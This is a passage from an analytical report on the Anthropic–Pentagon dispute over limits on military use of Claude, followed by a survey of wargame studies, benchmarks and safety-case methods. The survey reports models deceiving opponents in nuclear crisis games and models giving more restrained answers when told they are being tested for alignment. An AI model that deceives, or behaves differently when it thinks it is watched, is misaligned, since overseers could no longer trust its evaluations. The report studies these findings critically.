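The refusal is odd, given that Michael said in a podcast quoted by The Republic that he wanted "a reliable, steady partner" who would work with him on autonomy because "someday it'll be real". Both men seem to have thought these weapons still needed development. One possible explanation is that Anthropic wanted the research done before it gave permission, while Michael first wanted an assurance that his supplier would not "wig out in the middle" of the work.

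It is hard to say when the restriction would lapse, because Amodei named no test that Claude would have to pass and set a second condition, that autonomous weapons need "proper guardrails, which don't exist today". Oversight of that kind depends on institutions as well as on the model, so a very reliable Claude might not have been enough for him.

Anthropic also told the court that giving up its usage restrictions would "contradict our deeply held values". This is compatible with a temporary restriction, because refusing to sell unsafe products can be one of a company's values. But an official who read that sentence alongside Amodei's essay on "bright red lines" could reasonably have doubted that any test result would change Anthropic's mind.

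One could also object that the restriction covered too little. If Claude fails unpredictably, it can fail while recommending a target to an officer, who may miss the error because of automation bias. Requiring a human decision helps only if the person has the time and information to disagree. Anthropic's restriction applied only where human involvement ends altogether. Such a rule is easier to write into a contract than a standard for adequate review, but it does not follow closely from an argument about reliability.

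### Surveillance and the gap in the law

The restriction on surveillance rests much less on reliability. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, issued in March, summarised Anthropic's fear that Claude would collect too much information, which could break laws that protect civil liberties. Better models and narrower search tools could fix that problem.

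Amodei's main argument was about what a working system could do legally. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations from commercial sources without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can combine them into a detailed picture of the life of every person in the data. In an interview transcribed by Versolexis, Amodei said of this kind of mass analysis: "That isn't illegal; it was just never useful before the era of AI."

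The work involved used to be a practical limit. Suppose an analyst needs one working day to compile a profile of one person from purchased records. Profiling the roughly 260 million adults in the United States would then take a million analysts about a year. No agency could afford that, so Congress had little reason to forbid it. A model that does the same work cheaply removes the limit without any change in the law.

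This is why the words "all lawful uses" did not reassure Anthropic. Amodei told Michael by email that US law permits domestic surveillance, so a promise to obey the law would not rule out what worried him. In his public statement, Amodei noted that the intelligence agencies had themselves acknowledged privacy concerns about buying such data, and that members of Congress from both parties opposed the practice.

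The restriction on weapons should therefore end mainly when the evidence improves, and the one on surveillance mainly when the law does. Anthropic's standing on surveillance is also different, because it has no special expertise in how much privacy Americans should have. It was objecting to a use of its product, which a company is entitled to do, rather than reporting a technical defect.

### The Pentagon's replies

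Part of the disagreement was about facts, and evidence could settle it. The rest was about who has the right to decide.

| Question | Type of disagreement | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Is Claude reliable enough for a fully autonomous weapon? | Factual | Tests of the complete weapon in realistic conditions |
| Did Anthropic want the Pentagon to phone for permission? | Factual | The draft contracts and notes of the meeting |
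| Did the Pentagon intend either use? | Factual | Its plans and orders |
| Does the law allow mass analysis of purchased data? | Legal | Statutes and court rulings |
| Should the law allow it? | Political | Legislation |
| May a supplier refuse to support a lawful use? | Authority | A contract both sides accept, or legislation |

The Pentagon can check for itself how a lab's model performs. Before it approves a new Claude model for operations, the Pentagon and the cloud providers test the model's security and evaluate its behaviour. According to the district court, evaluators give the model prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its responses with baselines and with human answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these evaluations.

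The court took this description from Anthropic's own evidence. The company wanted to show that the Pentagon could detect a sabotaged model, and in its brief it called the government's process "rigorous and multilayered". That makes it harder for Anthropic to argue that only the developer understands the model. If the Pentagon's tests can find hidden sabotage, they should also find at least some ordinary failures.

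But tests with realistic prompts reveal little about how a weapon would perform, because sensors, software and an enemy all affect the result. As far as the court's account shows, the Pentagon has not claimed that Claude passed a test for autonomous killing. It replies that it can run such tests and should judge the results itself. The standards for testing autonomous weapons, including the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, come up later in this report.

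A Pentagon official told Albergotti that the department must follow US law regardless of Anthropic's usage policy, and that it "has only given out lawful orders". The department also has its own rules. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026), a senior official said that a human remains involved in every decision on whether to use nuclear weapons, and that nobody was considering a policy to hand that decision to AI.

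These rules do constrain officials, who can be investigated for breaking them. But the reply doesn't address Amodei's point that the law allows too much surveillance, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy on weapons. Hegseth had just directed the CDAO, in a memo, to bring all existing AI guidance into line with a strategy that put speed first. Anthropic wanted a promise that the Pentagon could not withdraw on its own.

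It is unclear how much that promise would have been worth. Anthropic cannot see into classified networks, so it would probably learn of a violation only from a leak or a complaint. An inspector general or a congressional committee would be more likely to find one.

Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons. The source quoted by ARY News said Anthropic was offering a "product safety judgment" and was not accusing the Pentagon of planning either use.

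The Pentagon did not want to do either of the two things Anthropic restricted, but it fought hard over the restrictions because, it said, nobody can foresee every situation in a war. Michael said he had presented one scenario after another, including a Chinese hypersonic missile and a swarm of drones, and that Anthropic had offered an exception for each. He concluded that exceptions could not work, because he could not predict what he would need in future. The official who spoke to Albergotti made the same point: "You can't lead tactical ops by exception."

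That is a serious practical objection, because a restriction with a growing list of exceptions is hard to apply quickly, and a commander who is unsure whether an exception applies may hesitate. Anthropic could have answered it with a general exception for defence against incoming weapons, and the phrase "missile defense and similar uses" suggests that it tried. But Michael refused to separate defensive from offensive weapons, which ruled out that solution.

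His objection is also hard to reconcile with Parnell's denial. Michael wanted a partner for work on autonomy, and The Republic reported that the military was pursuing greater autonomy for swarms of armed drones and underwater vehicles. Most likely, the Pentagon had no immediate plan to put Claude in charge of a weapon but did not want to rule it out. A denial of present intent does little to prevent the Pentagon from doing so later.

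### The disputed phone call

The Pentagon's most damaging accusation was that Anthropic wanted a say in live operations. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael wrote that the company had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He said in a later court declaration that this referred to a meeting on 4 December 2025. According to him, Anthropic's leaders had said that the Pentagon "would have to call Anthropic in real time to seek authorization" for an exception to one of the restrictions.

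Michael told the story more vividly to Pirate Wires. He described a hypersonic missile attack that left 90 seconds to respond, with no human able to stop it. In his telling, Anthropic's team said this might be an exception, "but just call me every time something happens". The Philadelphia Inquirer carried a slightly different version from a defence official, with an intercontinental missile and a meeting in January. (The December date is more likely, since Michael gave it in his declaration and Albergotti's sources also placed the exchange in early December.)

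Anthropic called the story "patently false". In its brief, the company denied ever saying it wanted any kind of approval role. The district court, which had the emails and draft language, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on the chain of decisions other than the usage policy.

The written record supports Anthropic's account of what it proposed to put in the contract, but doesn't show what was said in meetings. Michael and Anthropic agree that the company was willing to make an exception for missile defence, which narrows the dispute to whether the exception would have applied automatically. Someone from Anthropic may have offered to discuss unforeseen cases by phone, and Michael may have understood this as a requirement to ask permission. Neither side is a neutral witness. Anthropic had its reputation at stake, and The Next Web reported that Michael's financial disclosures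 showed stock in xAI, an Anthropic competitor.

Michael also complained in his memo that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of its technology during active operations. Albergotti traced the quarrel to the US raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. An Anthropic employee asked Palantir about Claude's role in the raid, and an alarmed Palantir executive told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied having expressed concern. The court noted that Michael identified no step the company took to stop the use, and that Amodei had confirmed Anthropic did not object to it.

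### The "private veto"

The Pentagon's deepest objection is about who controls military operations, and it does not depend on who said what on 4 December. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power" over those operations. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, in a post quoted by Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. On this view, it makes no difference whether Anthropic is right about Claude, because the president, unlike Amodei, can be voted out for misjudging the risk.

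The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to the Trump administration, developed the argument in a brief supporting the government. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that it cannot become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". On this view, a supplier that can withhold, alter or place conditions on an important technology creates an operational risk even if it has no wish to sabotage anything. The institute added in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* that operational control "can't rest with a private permission structure".

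Taken literally, the word "veto" is wrong, because Anthropic had no means of stopping a particular decision. Once Claude is running on a classified network, the company cannot change it or shut it down. Anthropic's restrictions were also known in advance, like the stated limits of any other product, and the company repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

AFPI's argument does not depend on Anthropic having a literal veto, however. If the Pentagon intends to honor its contract, one of its lawyers might have to decide quickly whether a planned operation counts as "lethal autonomous warfare". The model could also refuse a request. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had built safeguards against these two uses into its models as well as its contracts. Testing should reveal most such refusals, but it may not reveal all of them.

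Anthropic's leverage came mainly from its control over future models. A deployed copy of Claude does not change, but Hegseth wanted each new release within 30 days, and only Anthropic could supply a new Claude. In February 2026 Claude was also among the few models available for classified work, so the Pentagon could not replace it immediately, and Hegseth allowed six months to do so. AFPI has good reason to treat that dependence as a risk.

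However, dependence on one supplier is a reason to have several, and perhaps to end a contract with a supplier whose terms are unacceptable. Anthropic never disputed the Pentagon's right to do that. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw policy on AI weapons in the Biden administration, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the Pentagon did not trust Anthropic to be a reliable vendor, while Anthropic feared misuse of its technology. If the Pentagon had bought another model instead, neither would have needed to trust the other. Two federal courts have reached different results on whether the Pentagon could lawfully go further and designate the company a supply chain risk.

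Testing Claude cannot settle whether a company should be free to attach conditions when it sells a model to the military. Thayer's principle is that the people most accountable to the public should set the terms of war. That supports the Pentagon against Anthropic, but it supports Congress at least as well. Amodei was also asking Congress to act, according to the summary of a February interview in The Singju Post (2026). Albergotti cited a similar argument from the legal publication Lawfare, which objected to a defence secretary and a start-up's chief executive settling these rules by haggling.

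## Experiments with language models in military decisions

Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon published tests of Claude's reliability during their dispute over the model. Outside researchers have published experiments on language models in military scenarios, and a few on how people respond to a machine's advice. Most of the model experiments put the model in charge of a country in a crisis, probably because researchers can invent a crisis without access to classified data. The Pentagon mostly uses models for lower-level tasks, to sort information and draft options, so the results only partly apply to its work.

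### Simulated crises

In a wargame, players take roles in an imagined conflict and choose actions turn by turn. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) used language models for all the players in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each run, copies of a single model controlled eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. After each day, GPT-3.5 summarised the consequences. The team tested five models in three scenarios, with ten runs of each combination.

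All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. In some runs, escalation rose by more than 50 per cent in a single turn, with no predictable pattern. In the scenario that began peacefully, nuclear strikes made up 0.21 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions, or about 1.2 strikes per simulation, since each simulation contained hundreds of actions. GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none in any scenario. A raw version of GPT-4, without the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm, chose nuclear strikes about 7 per cent of the time, once giving the reason "We have it! Let's use it."

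Even in the peaceful scenario, Rivera and colleagues had given some countries the goal of overturning the existing order. The researchers called their work a proof of concept and warned that the prompts probably affected the results.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how national security experts and language models played a game about a confrontation between the United States and China near Taiwan. The 214 experts played in 48 teams, and three OpenAI models simulated teams in 80 games for each version of the set-up. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing than the experts to let an AI weapon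 handle targeting. The models' choices did not differ significantly when the prompt described the simulated players as pacifists rather than aggressive sociopaths.

A model that differs from experts is not necessarily wrong, though, and the designers made sure the game had no best move. There were also only 48 human teams, so finding no difference is fairly weak evidence of agreement.

Two years later, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other as the leaders of two nuclear superpowers. They played 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both models announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

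At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Claude used tactical weapons in 86 per cent of its games but never went as far as all-out nuclear war. Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a rule that simulates accidents raised its less extreme choice to the maximum.

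GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. This difference is alarming if a model will be tested without time pressure and then used in urgent situations. But Payne wrote the deadlines into particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios could have contributed to the difference.

A bigger problem is that the rules of the game rewarded escalation. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and enough territory won the game. The models saw the results of earlier turns, so they could learn that escalating helped them win. Some prompts also included a statement that the opportunity might not come again. Payne's result is therefore good evidence that these models will use nuclear weapons when a game rewards it, but much weaker evidence of what they would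 recommend to a government.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected to reproduce the escalation but at first could not. Models playing two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute found ways out of the crisis, even when one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. The models started using nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. They suggest that the objective in the game causes the escalation, while other analysts blame training texts that contain a lot about deterrence and little about backing down. Both could be right, since training may affect how a model pursues a goal. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and also let the models write their own moves instead of picking from a menu, so they could not say which change mattered.

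The largest test so far uses multiple-choice questions instead of a game. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and put them to eight models. They varied the country and the wording and asked each question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. The team came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, and Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models and has also worked on military decision systems. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) rejects letting AI make nuclear decisions. The reason for testing is that a model may still influence the analysis that reaches the people who make those decisions.

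In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, but they chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent. The questions left out many realistic options, such as consulting allies or asking for more information. When the team added "None of the above" to a sample of the crisis questions, models chose it 19 per cent of the time, though most of the alternatives they suggested were close to an option already on the list.

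| Study | Set-up | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Eight countries, 14 days, 27 actions to choose from | At most 0.21% of actions, excluding the raw model |
| Payne | Two superpowers, escalation wins territory | Tactical use in 95% of games |
| League and Dawson | Two rivals, free-form moves | None until one side had a set objective |
| Jensen and colleagues | Single multiple-choice questions | Under 2% of answers in crisis scenarios |

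GPT-5.2 took part in both Payne's games and the multiple-choice test, so its results can be used to compare the two methods. Part of the gap arises because the test measures nuclear use per decision, while Payne's figure is per game. If a model chose nuclear use in 2 per cent of its decisions, independently each time, it would do so at least once in about 28 per cent of 16-turn games (1 − 0.98^16). GPT-5.2 did so in 64 per cent of Payne's games, which were about that long on average. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the rules, the deadlines and the build-up of a long crisis, so any single figure for how often a model chooses nuclear use depends mostly on the design of the test.

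Another weakness of Rivera and colleagues' method is that a language model also described what happened after each move. In *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, Matlin (2026) calls this kind of problem "escalation-through-adjudication", because the model that decides the outcomes can itself escalate a conflict. Matlin still thinks open-ended wargames are useful for exposing a model's failures, as long as nobody treats a good result as proof of safety.

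### Asking the same question twice

*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), by Shrivastava and colleagues, tested whether five models would give the same advice each time they were asked the same question, as an officer would expect. The models answered in their own words, and every model's answers differed far more than changes of phrasing would explain. GPT-4 was the least consistent, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most.

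Newer models also give inconsistent answers. In Jensen and colleagues' test, all five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. The figure ranged from 25 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 24 per cent of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini, the most consistent model, also chose nuclear use most often.

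Both studies set the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, to 1. A lower setting would probably have made answers to identical prompts more uniform, but a small change of wording could still have produced a different answer. A fairer objection than the temperature setting is that Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. Experts also disagree with one another about crises, and sometimes contradict themselves.

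Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. This difference may reflect the countries' different nuclear doctrines rather than bias. Adding sentences to the prompt about a threat to the country's survival and the option of a nuclear strike raised the rate by at most eight percentage points.

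*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Jensen et al., 2026) tested nine models in an artificial game in which only one side has nuclear weapons and launching them wins. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than when they reasoned in English. Several refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use, but all nine took part when the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game.

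*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested newer models than any of these studies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Twenty models rated their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100 in 32 scenarios, with ten repetitions. Chupilkin then repeated the experiment with one sentence added at the start: "You are tested for alignment with human values". Willingness fell for every model, and the average fell from about 21 to 7. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating fell from 27 to almost zero.

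The sentence also changed which facts influenced the models most. Without it, the probability of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models, but when it was included, civilian casualties had the largest influence on 12.

This does not show that the models were hiding their real views, because the experiment had no neutral extra sentence for comparison, and a model could reasonably have taken the words "human values" as an instruction to care about them. But the finding is a warning for the Pentagon's evaluators, who use prompts that imitate real tasks. If a prompt still looks like a test, a good result may not carry over to the real task.

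### Military benchmarks and deceptive inputs

Some newer benchmarks test whether a model knows and follows military rules, so its answers can be marked right or wrong, unlike its choices in a crisis game. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) put 519 questions based on US military doctrine, including the law of war, to 21 models. It measured how often they answered correctly and how often they refused, and found substantial differences between them. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested nine leading models on military decisions and reported "severe and systemic capability gaps". Closed models, which only their developers can distribute, consistently did better than open ones.

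*WARBENCH* therefore somewhat supports the Pentagon's choice of commercial suppliers, though the best model in a comparison can still be too weak for the job. *ARMOR 2025* has a different limitation, because a model that correctly states the rule against attacking civilians may still fail to notice that a building in a report is a school. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) comes closer to that problem by measuring legal risk, moral harm and regional bias in models' military decisions. It argues that the debate over autonomous weapons has drawn attention away from the models that already support decisions about force.

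All of these tests assume that the information in the prompt is accurate. An enemy will try to corrupt it, for example through the kind of data poisoning that officials worried about with Grok.

The closest published evidence on false information in a crisis comes from Payne's games, where models could lie to each other about their intentions. When the stakes were low, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time. Once it was using nuclear options, it usually acted more aggressively than it had announced, and its opponents failed to adjust even though they could see the pattern. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2 might be using empty threats to hide a real strike, but it then predicted another threat, and GPT-5.2 attacked.

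Models can therefore detect signs of deception without acting on them. People do this too, and Payne's games had no human players, so it is unclear whether the models did worse than people would have. It is also unclear how far the finding applies to forged reports or hidden instructions, since the models in these games had good reason to distrust everything an opponent told them.

### People who receive the advice

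When a person makes the final decision, the quality of the decision depends largely on whether that person can tell good advice from bad. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the best-known military experiment on this, run in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeats the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compares them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original sample.

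The participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. Most then received a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, and they could change their answer. Some of the recommendations were wrong. The cadets switched to incorrect AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the civilians. The researchers concluded that military education and experience with AI may reduce automation bias.

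Those percentages understate the problem because they include trials in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the estimates were 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the civilians, so the cadets still did much better.

A second result is more doubtful. Kahn and colleagues reported that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and concluded that distrust of machines was the more common error. But they counted anyone who did not switch answers as rejecting the advice, apparently including people whose first answer was already correct. The cadets had 1,180 easier rounds in total, and about 44 per cent of rounds came with AI advice, so about 519 of the easier rounds should have included it. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to have left out almost none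 of the cases in which the AI agreed with a cadet's first answer. If so, the 45 per cent figure greatly overstates the distrust.

The experiment's conditions were also close to a best case. The analysis of errors covers only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. An officer who reads a model's summary of 200 intelligence reports has no such guide. The participants also saw only a recommendation, whereas a language model can argue for its answer and reply to objections.

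The cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested as when they read that testing was still under way. That is sensible if the label is true, but it means that an official who describes a model as tested also changes how carefully people check it, even if the tests covered only security. People may also check better models less carefully. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research that found people make more of these errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

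In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong et al., 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a language model, talking to another person or receiving no advice. They rated the language models as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic. Donations did not differ between the three groups.

People can admire a chatbot's advice without following it, which is mildly reassuring. However, the human advisers did not change the donations either, so people may just be hard to sway on this decision. Someone choosing a charity already has values to draw on, while an analyst who asks a model what is in a set of reports may have nothing but its answer to go on.

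### What carries over to military use

A model playing a president in a simulation chooses between war and compromise, and reasonable people disagree about which is right. A targeting assistant handles many questions that have a right answer, such as whether two reports describe the same vehicle. A model's willingness to start a nuclear war is almost no indication of how well it answers questions of that kind.

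Inconsistency is more relevant, because if two runs give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one is wrong. The rate of inconsistency will depend on the task. In Jensen and colleagues' test, the five runs agreed on 99 per cent of the questions about whether a country should seek nuclear weapons, where nearly every answer was no, but on fewer than half of the crisis questions. The Pentagon could measure the rate for its own tasks quite cheaply by running a sample of real prompts several times with small changes in wording.

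Studies since 2024 have repeatedly found instability and sensitivity to framing across several generations of models. The tendency to escalate without much provocation now looks weaker. The models that Jensen and colleagues tested rarely chose nuclear use, and those that League and Dawson tested found peaceful solutions until they were given an aggressive goal. The earlier finding that models cannot play different characters may no longer hold either. In Lamparth and colleagues' study, simulated pacifists behaved like simulated sociopaths, but the models in the 2026 test adapted to the country they were advising. For example, a quarter of the sampled answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. These tests differ in many ways besides the models, so better models are only one possible explanation for the changes.

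Results for one version of a model don't reliably predict how the next will behave. Claude 2 was among the most restrained models in 2024, Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in most of Payne's games, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use in the multiple-choice test. Some of that variation comes from differences between the tests, but it would be rash to generalize from any of these results to all Claude models. The experiments also tested commercial models, whereas the Pentagon has used Claude Gov.

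Payne published in February 2026. By late August, when Chupilkin collected data, the models Chupilkin tested already included successors to all three of Payne's: GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of release, so most published experiments will cover models that the Pentagon has already replaced. The methods can still be used after the results are out of date, but someone with access to the current model would have to rerun the experiments.

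## What it would take to show that a model is ready

Even if the Pentagon reran such experiments on its current models, an official would still have to decide whether the results were good enough for a particular job. British engineers who build reactors, warships and weapons justify that kind of decision with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

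The method developed in Britain's nuclear industry, where an operator must justify a plant's safety to a regulator in writing before running it. The Ministry of Defence adopted it for military equipment. *ACCESS* (2024), a paper on designing safety-critical systems around such safety arguments, cites British defence documents on ship safety from 1996, safety-related software from 1997 and safety management from 2007.

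The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests safety cases for general-purpose AI too. A safety case puts the burden of proof on developers, who have to identify the hazards and show that the risk stays below the regulator's limit. But the Pentagon largely regulates its own weapons, so the officials who set the limit and judge the case would work for the department that wants to use the model.

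### Writing a safety case for a model

As an illustration, imagine that the Pentagon wants a model to decide whether two drone reports describe the same vehicle. A very short safety case might look like this:

| Part | Illustrative content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In this region, and after an analyst's check, this version of the model wrongly matches two reports less than once in 1,000 uses |
| Argument | The model rarely makes this error, analysts catch most of the errors it does make, and a wrong match cannot lead to a strike without further checks |
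| Evidence | The model's error rate on recent reports it has never seen, the share of planted errors that analysts catch, and the results of attempts to fool the model |
| When the claim lapses | The lab changes the model, the reports come from a new region or sensor, the enemy starts faking vehicles, or analysts get less time per report |

This case doesn't cover summarising the same reports, or matching people instead of vehicles. It also lapses when a new model arrives, even if the new one scores higher on every public benchmark. The lab and the Pentagon would have to write it together, since each has only part of the knowledge required.

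The *International AI Safety Report* says that a safety case may leave out important risks. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, but an official review found that it missed the most serious dangers, partly because the people who wrote it assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe. A command that has used a model for a year without noticing a serious mistake could easily reason the same way.

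*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) applies similar ideas to the Pentagon. Under its framework, a project team prepares for assurance, establishes it and then maintains it, following a written plan that covers the system's whole life and considers safety, security, law and performance together. The paper attributes the slow adoption of many AI systems partly to uncertainty about testing and requirements. If that is right, a clear standard could speed up adoption, because suppliers would know in advance what evidence to provide.

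Khlaaf, the safety engineer who criticised OpenAI's 2024 policy, doubts that the labs' usual evidence is good enough. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), written with Sarah Myers West, she calls capability evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) "a weak substitute" for the military's established tests of whether a system is fit for its purpose. A capability evaluation might show that a model can solve hard intelligence problems, but it does not show how often the model gets easy ones wrong.

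General-purpose models make this difficult because nobody designed them for one purpose. The Pentagon can partly solve this problem by choosing a purpose and testing for it. But testers cannot list every input a language model might receive, because it accepts any text, whereas an autopilot receives a limited set of measurements. Khlaaf's objection is therefore very strong against approving a model for the whole department, but weaker against approving it for a narrow task with inputs that the Pentagon controls.

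### How many trials are enough

The simplest evidence for a low failure rate is a long run of trials without a failure. If a model fails each independent trial with probability p, it passes all n trials with probability (1 − p)^n. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, testers can rule out any value of p that would make such a run less than 5 per cent likely. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

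| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 or higher | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 or higher | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 or higher | About 300,000 |

To support a claim that a model's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers need about 4,700 trials if it fails once and about 6,300 if it fails twice. They also have to set the number of trials in advance, because a team that starts again after every failure will eventually get a clean run by luck, which doesn't show that the failure rate is below the limit.

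Published benchmarks are small by this standard. A perfect score on the 519 questions about military doctrine in *ARMOR 2025* would rule out only error rates above about 0.6 per cent. That would be plenty for a model that drafts memos, but a model that proposes a thousand targets a day could still make several mistakes daily.

The bound also holds only if the trials are independent, and a team can easily write 3,000 prompts that are not. It might invent 100 scenarios and reword each one 30 times. If the model passes or fails all 30 versions together, the team effectively has only 100 trials, and the upper bound is 3 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

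### Unfamiliar conditions and enemy deception

The trials must also resemble the cases the model will face in use. A model might pass 3,000 trials without an error before a war, but one wartime case in 20 might be of a type missing from those trials, such as vehicles under a new kind of camouflage. If the model gets half of those cases wrong, its overall error rate is at least 2.5 per cent, which is 25 times the upper bound of 0.1 per cent implied by the trials. Another 3,000 trials of the old type would not reveal the problem.

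An enemy can make a model fail more often than it did in testing by choosing the cases it sees. A model that mistakes a decoy for a missile launcher once in 1,000 images looks excellent in an ordinary test, but an enemy who finds out which decoy works can build hundreds of them. Every copy of the model has the same weakness, whereas a trick that fools one analyst may not fool the next. The failure rate then depends on how hard the enemy tries, which no fixed set of test cases can measure. A red team can provide a useful estimate of how much effort it takes to fool the model, but that estimate does not set an upper bound on the failure rate.

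*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) argues that the problem is insoluble in close ground combat. Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009 and authorised fire on a position that radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated was the enemy's. It was the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little clutter, but argues that a street full of rubble, civilians and hidden fighters requires judgement that more data and computing power cannot supply.

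The story is good evidence that the task is hard, but weaker evidence that machines should never do it. An experienced leader with excellent information made this mistake, and Ramos thinks that software that flagged contradictions between the reports might have changed the outcome. Whether a machine would make more mistakes than people in such conditions is partly an empirical question, which testers could study in realistic exercises. The story also shows that several observers of the same confusing scene can all be wrong.

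### Adding human reviewers

When a person checks the model's output, the safety case has to cover the person as well. In a hypothetical headquarters, a model proposes 1,000 targets a day and 2 per cent of them are wrong, which makes 20 errors. Reviewers who catch 90 per cent of the errors miss 2 a day, while those who catch 50 per cent miss 10. Over 30 days, with the same model, the first group would miss 60 wrong targets and the second 300.

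The catch rate will depend on how much time the reviewers have. Five people working eight-hour shifts would have 2.4 minutes for each target, and 25 people would have 12. If the Pentagon tested the reviewers with 12 minutes per target and then deployed five of them, the measured catch rate would probably be much too high.

Testers can estimate the catch rate by planting known errors among the model's proposals. If reviewers find 90 out of 100, the true rate is probably between 83 and 94 per cent. Similarly, if testers find that 20 of 1,000 sampled proposals are wrong, the model's true error rate is probably between 1.3 and 3.1 per cent. If both rates are at the bad end of their ranges, the headquarters would miss about five wrong targets a day instead of two.

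Even this calculation assumes that reviewers are equally good at catching every kind of mistake. They will probably notice a target in the middle of a lake, but if they rely on the same outdated photograph as the model, they won't notice that a building has changed hands. The *International AI Safety Report* recommends several independent layers of defence, so that one can still work if another fails. Reviewers are more independent of the model if they have their own sources of information.

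### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon already requires much of this evidence for autonomous weapons. The main rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012 and revised in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It distinguishes autonomous weapons, which once activated can select and engage targets without further operator intervention, from semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected.

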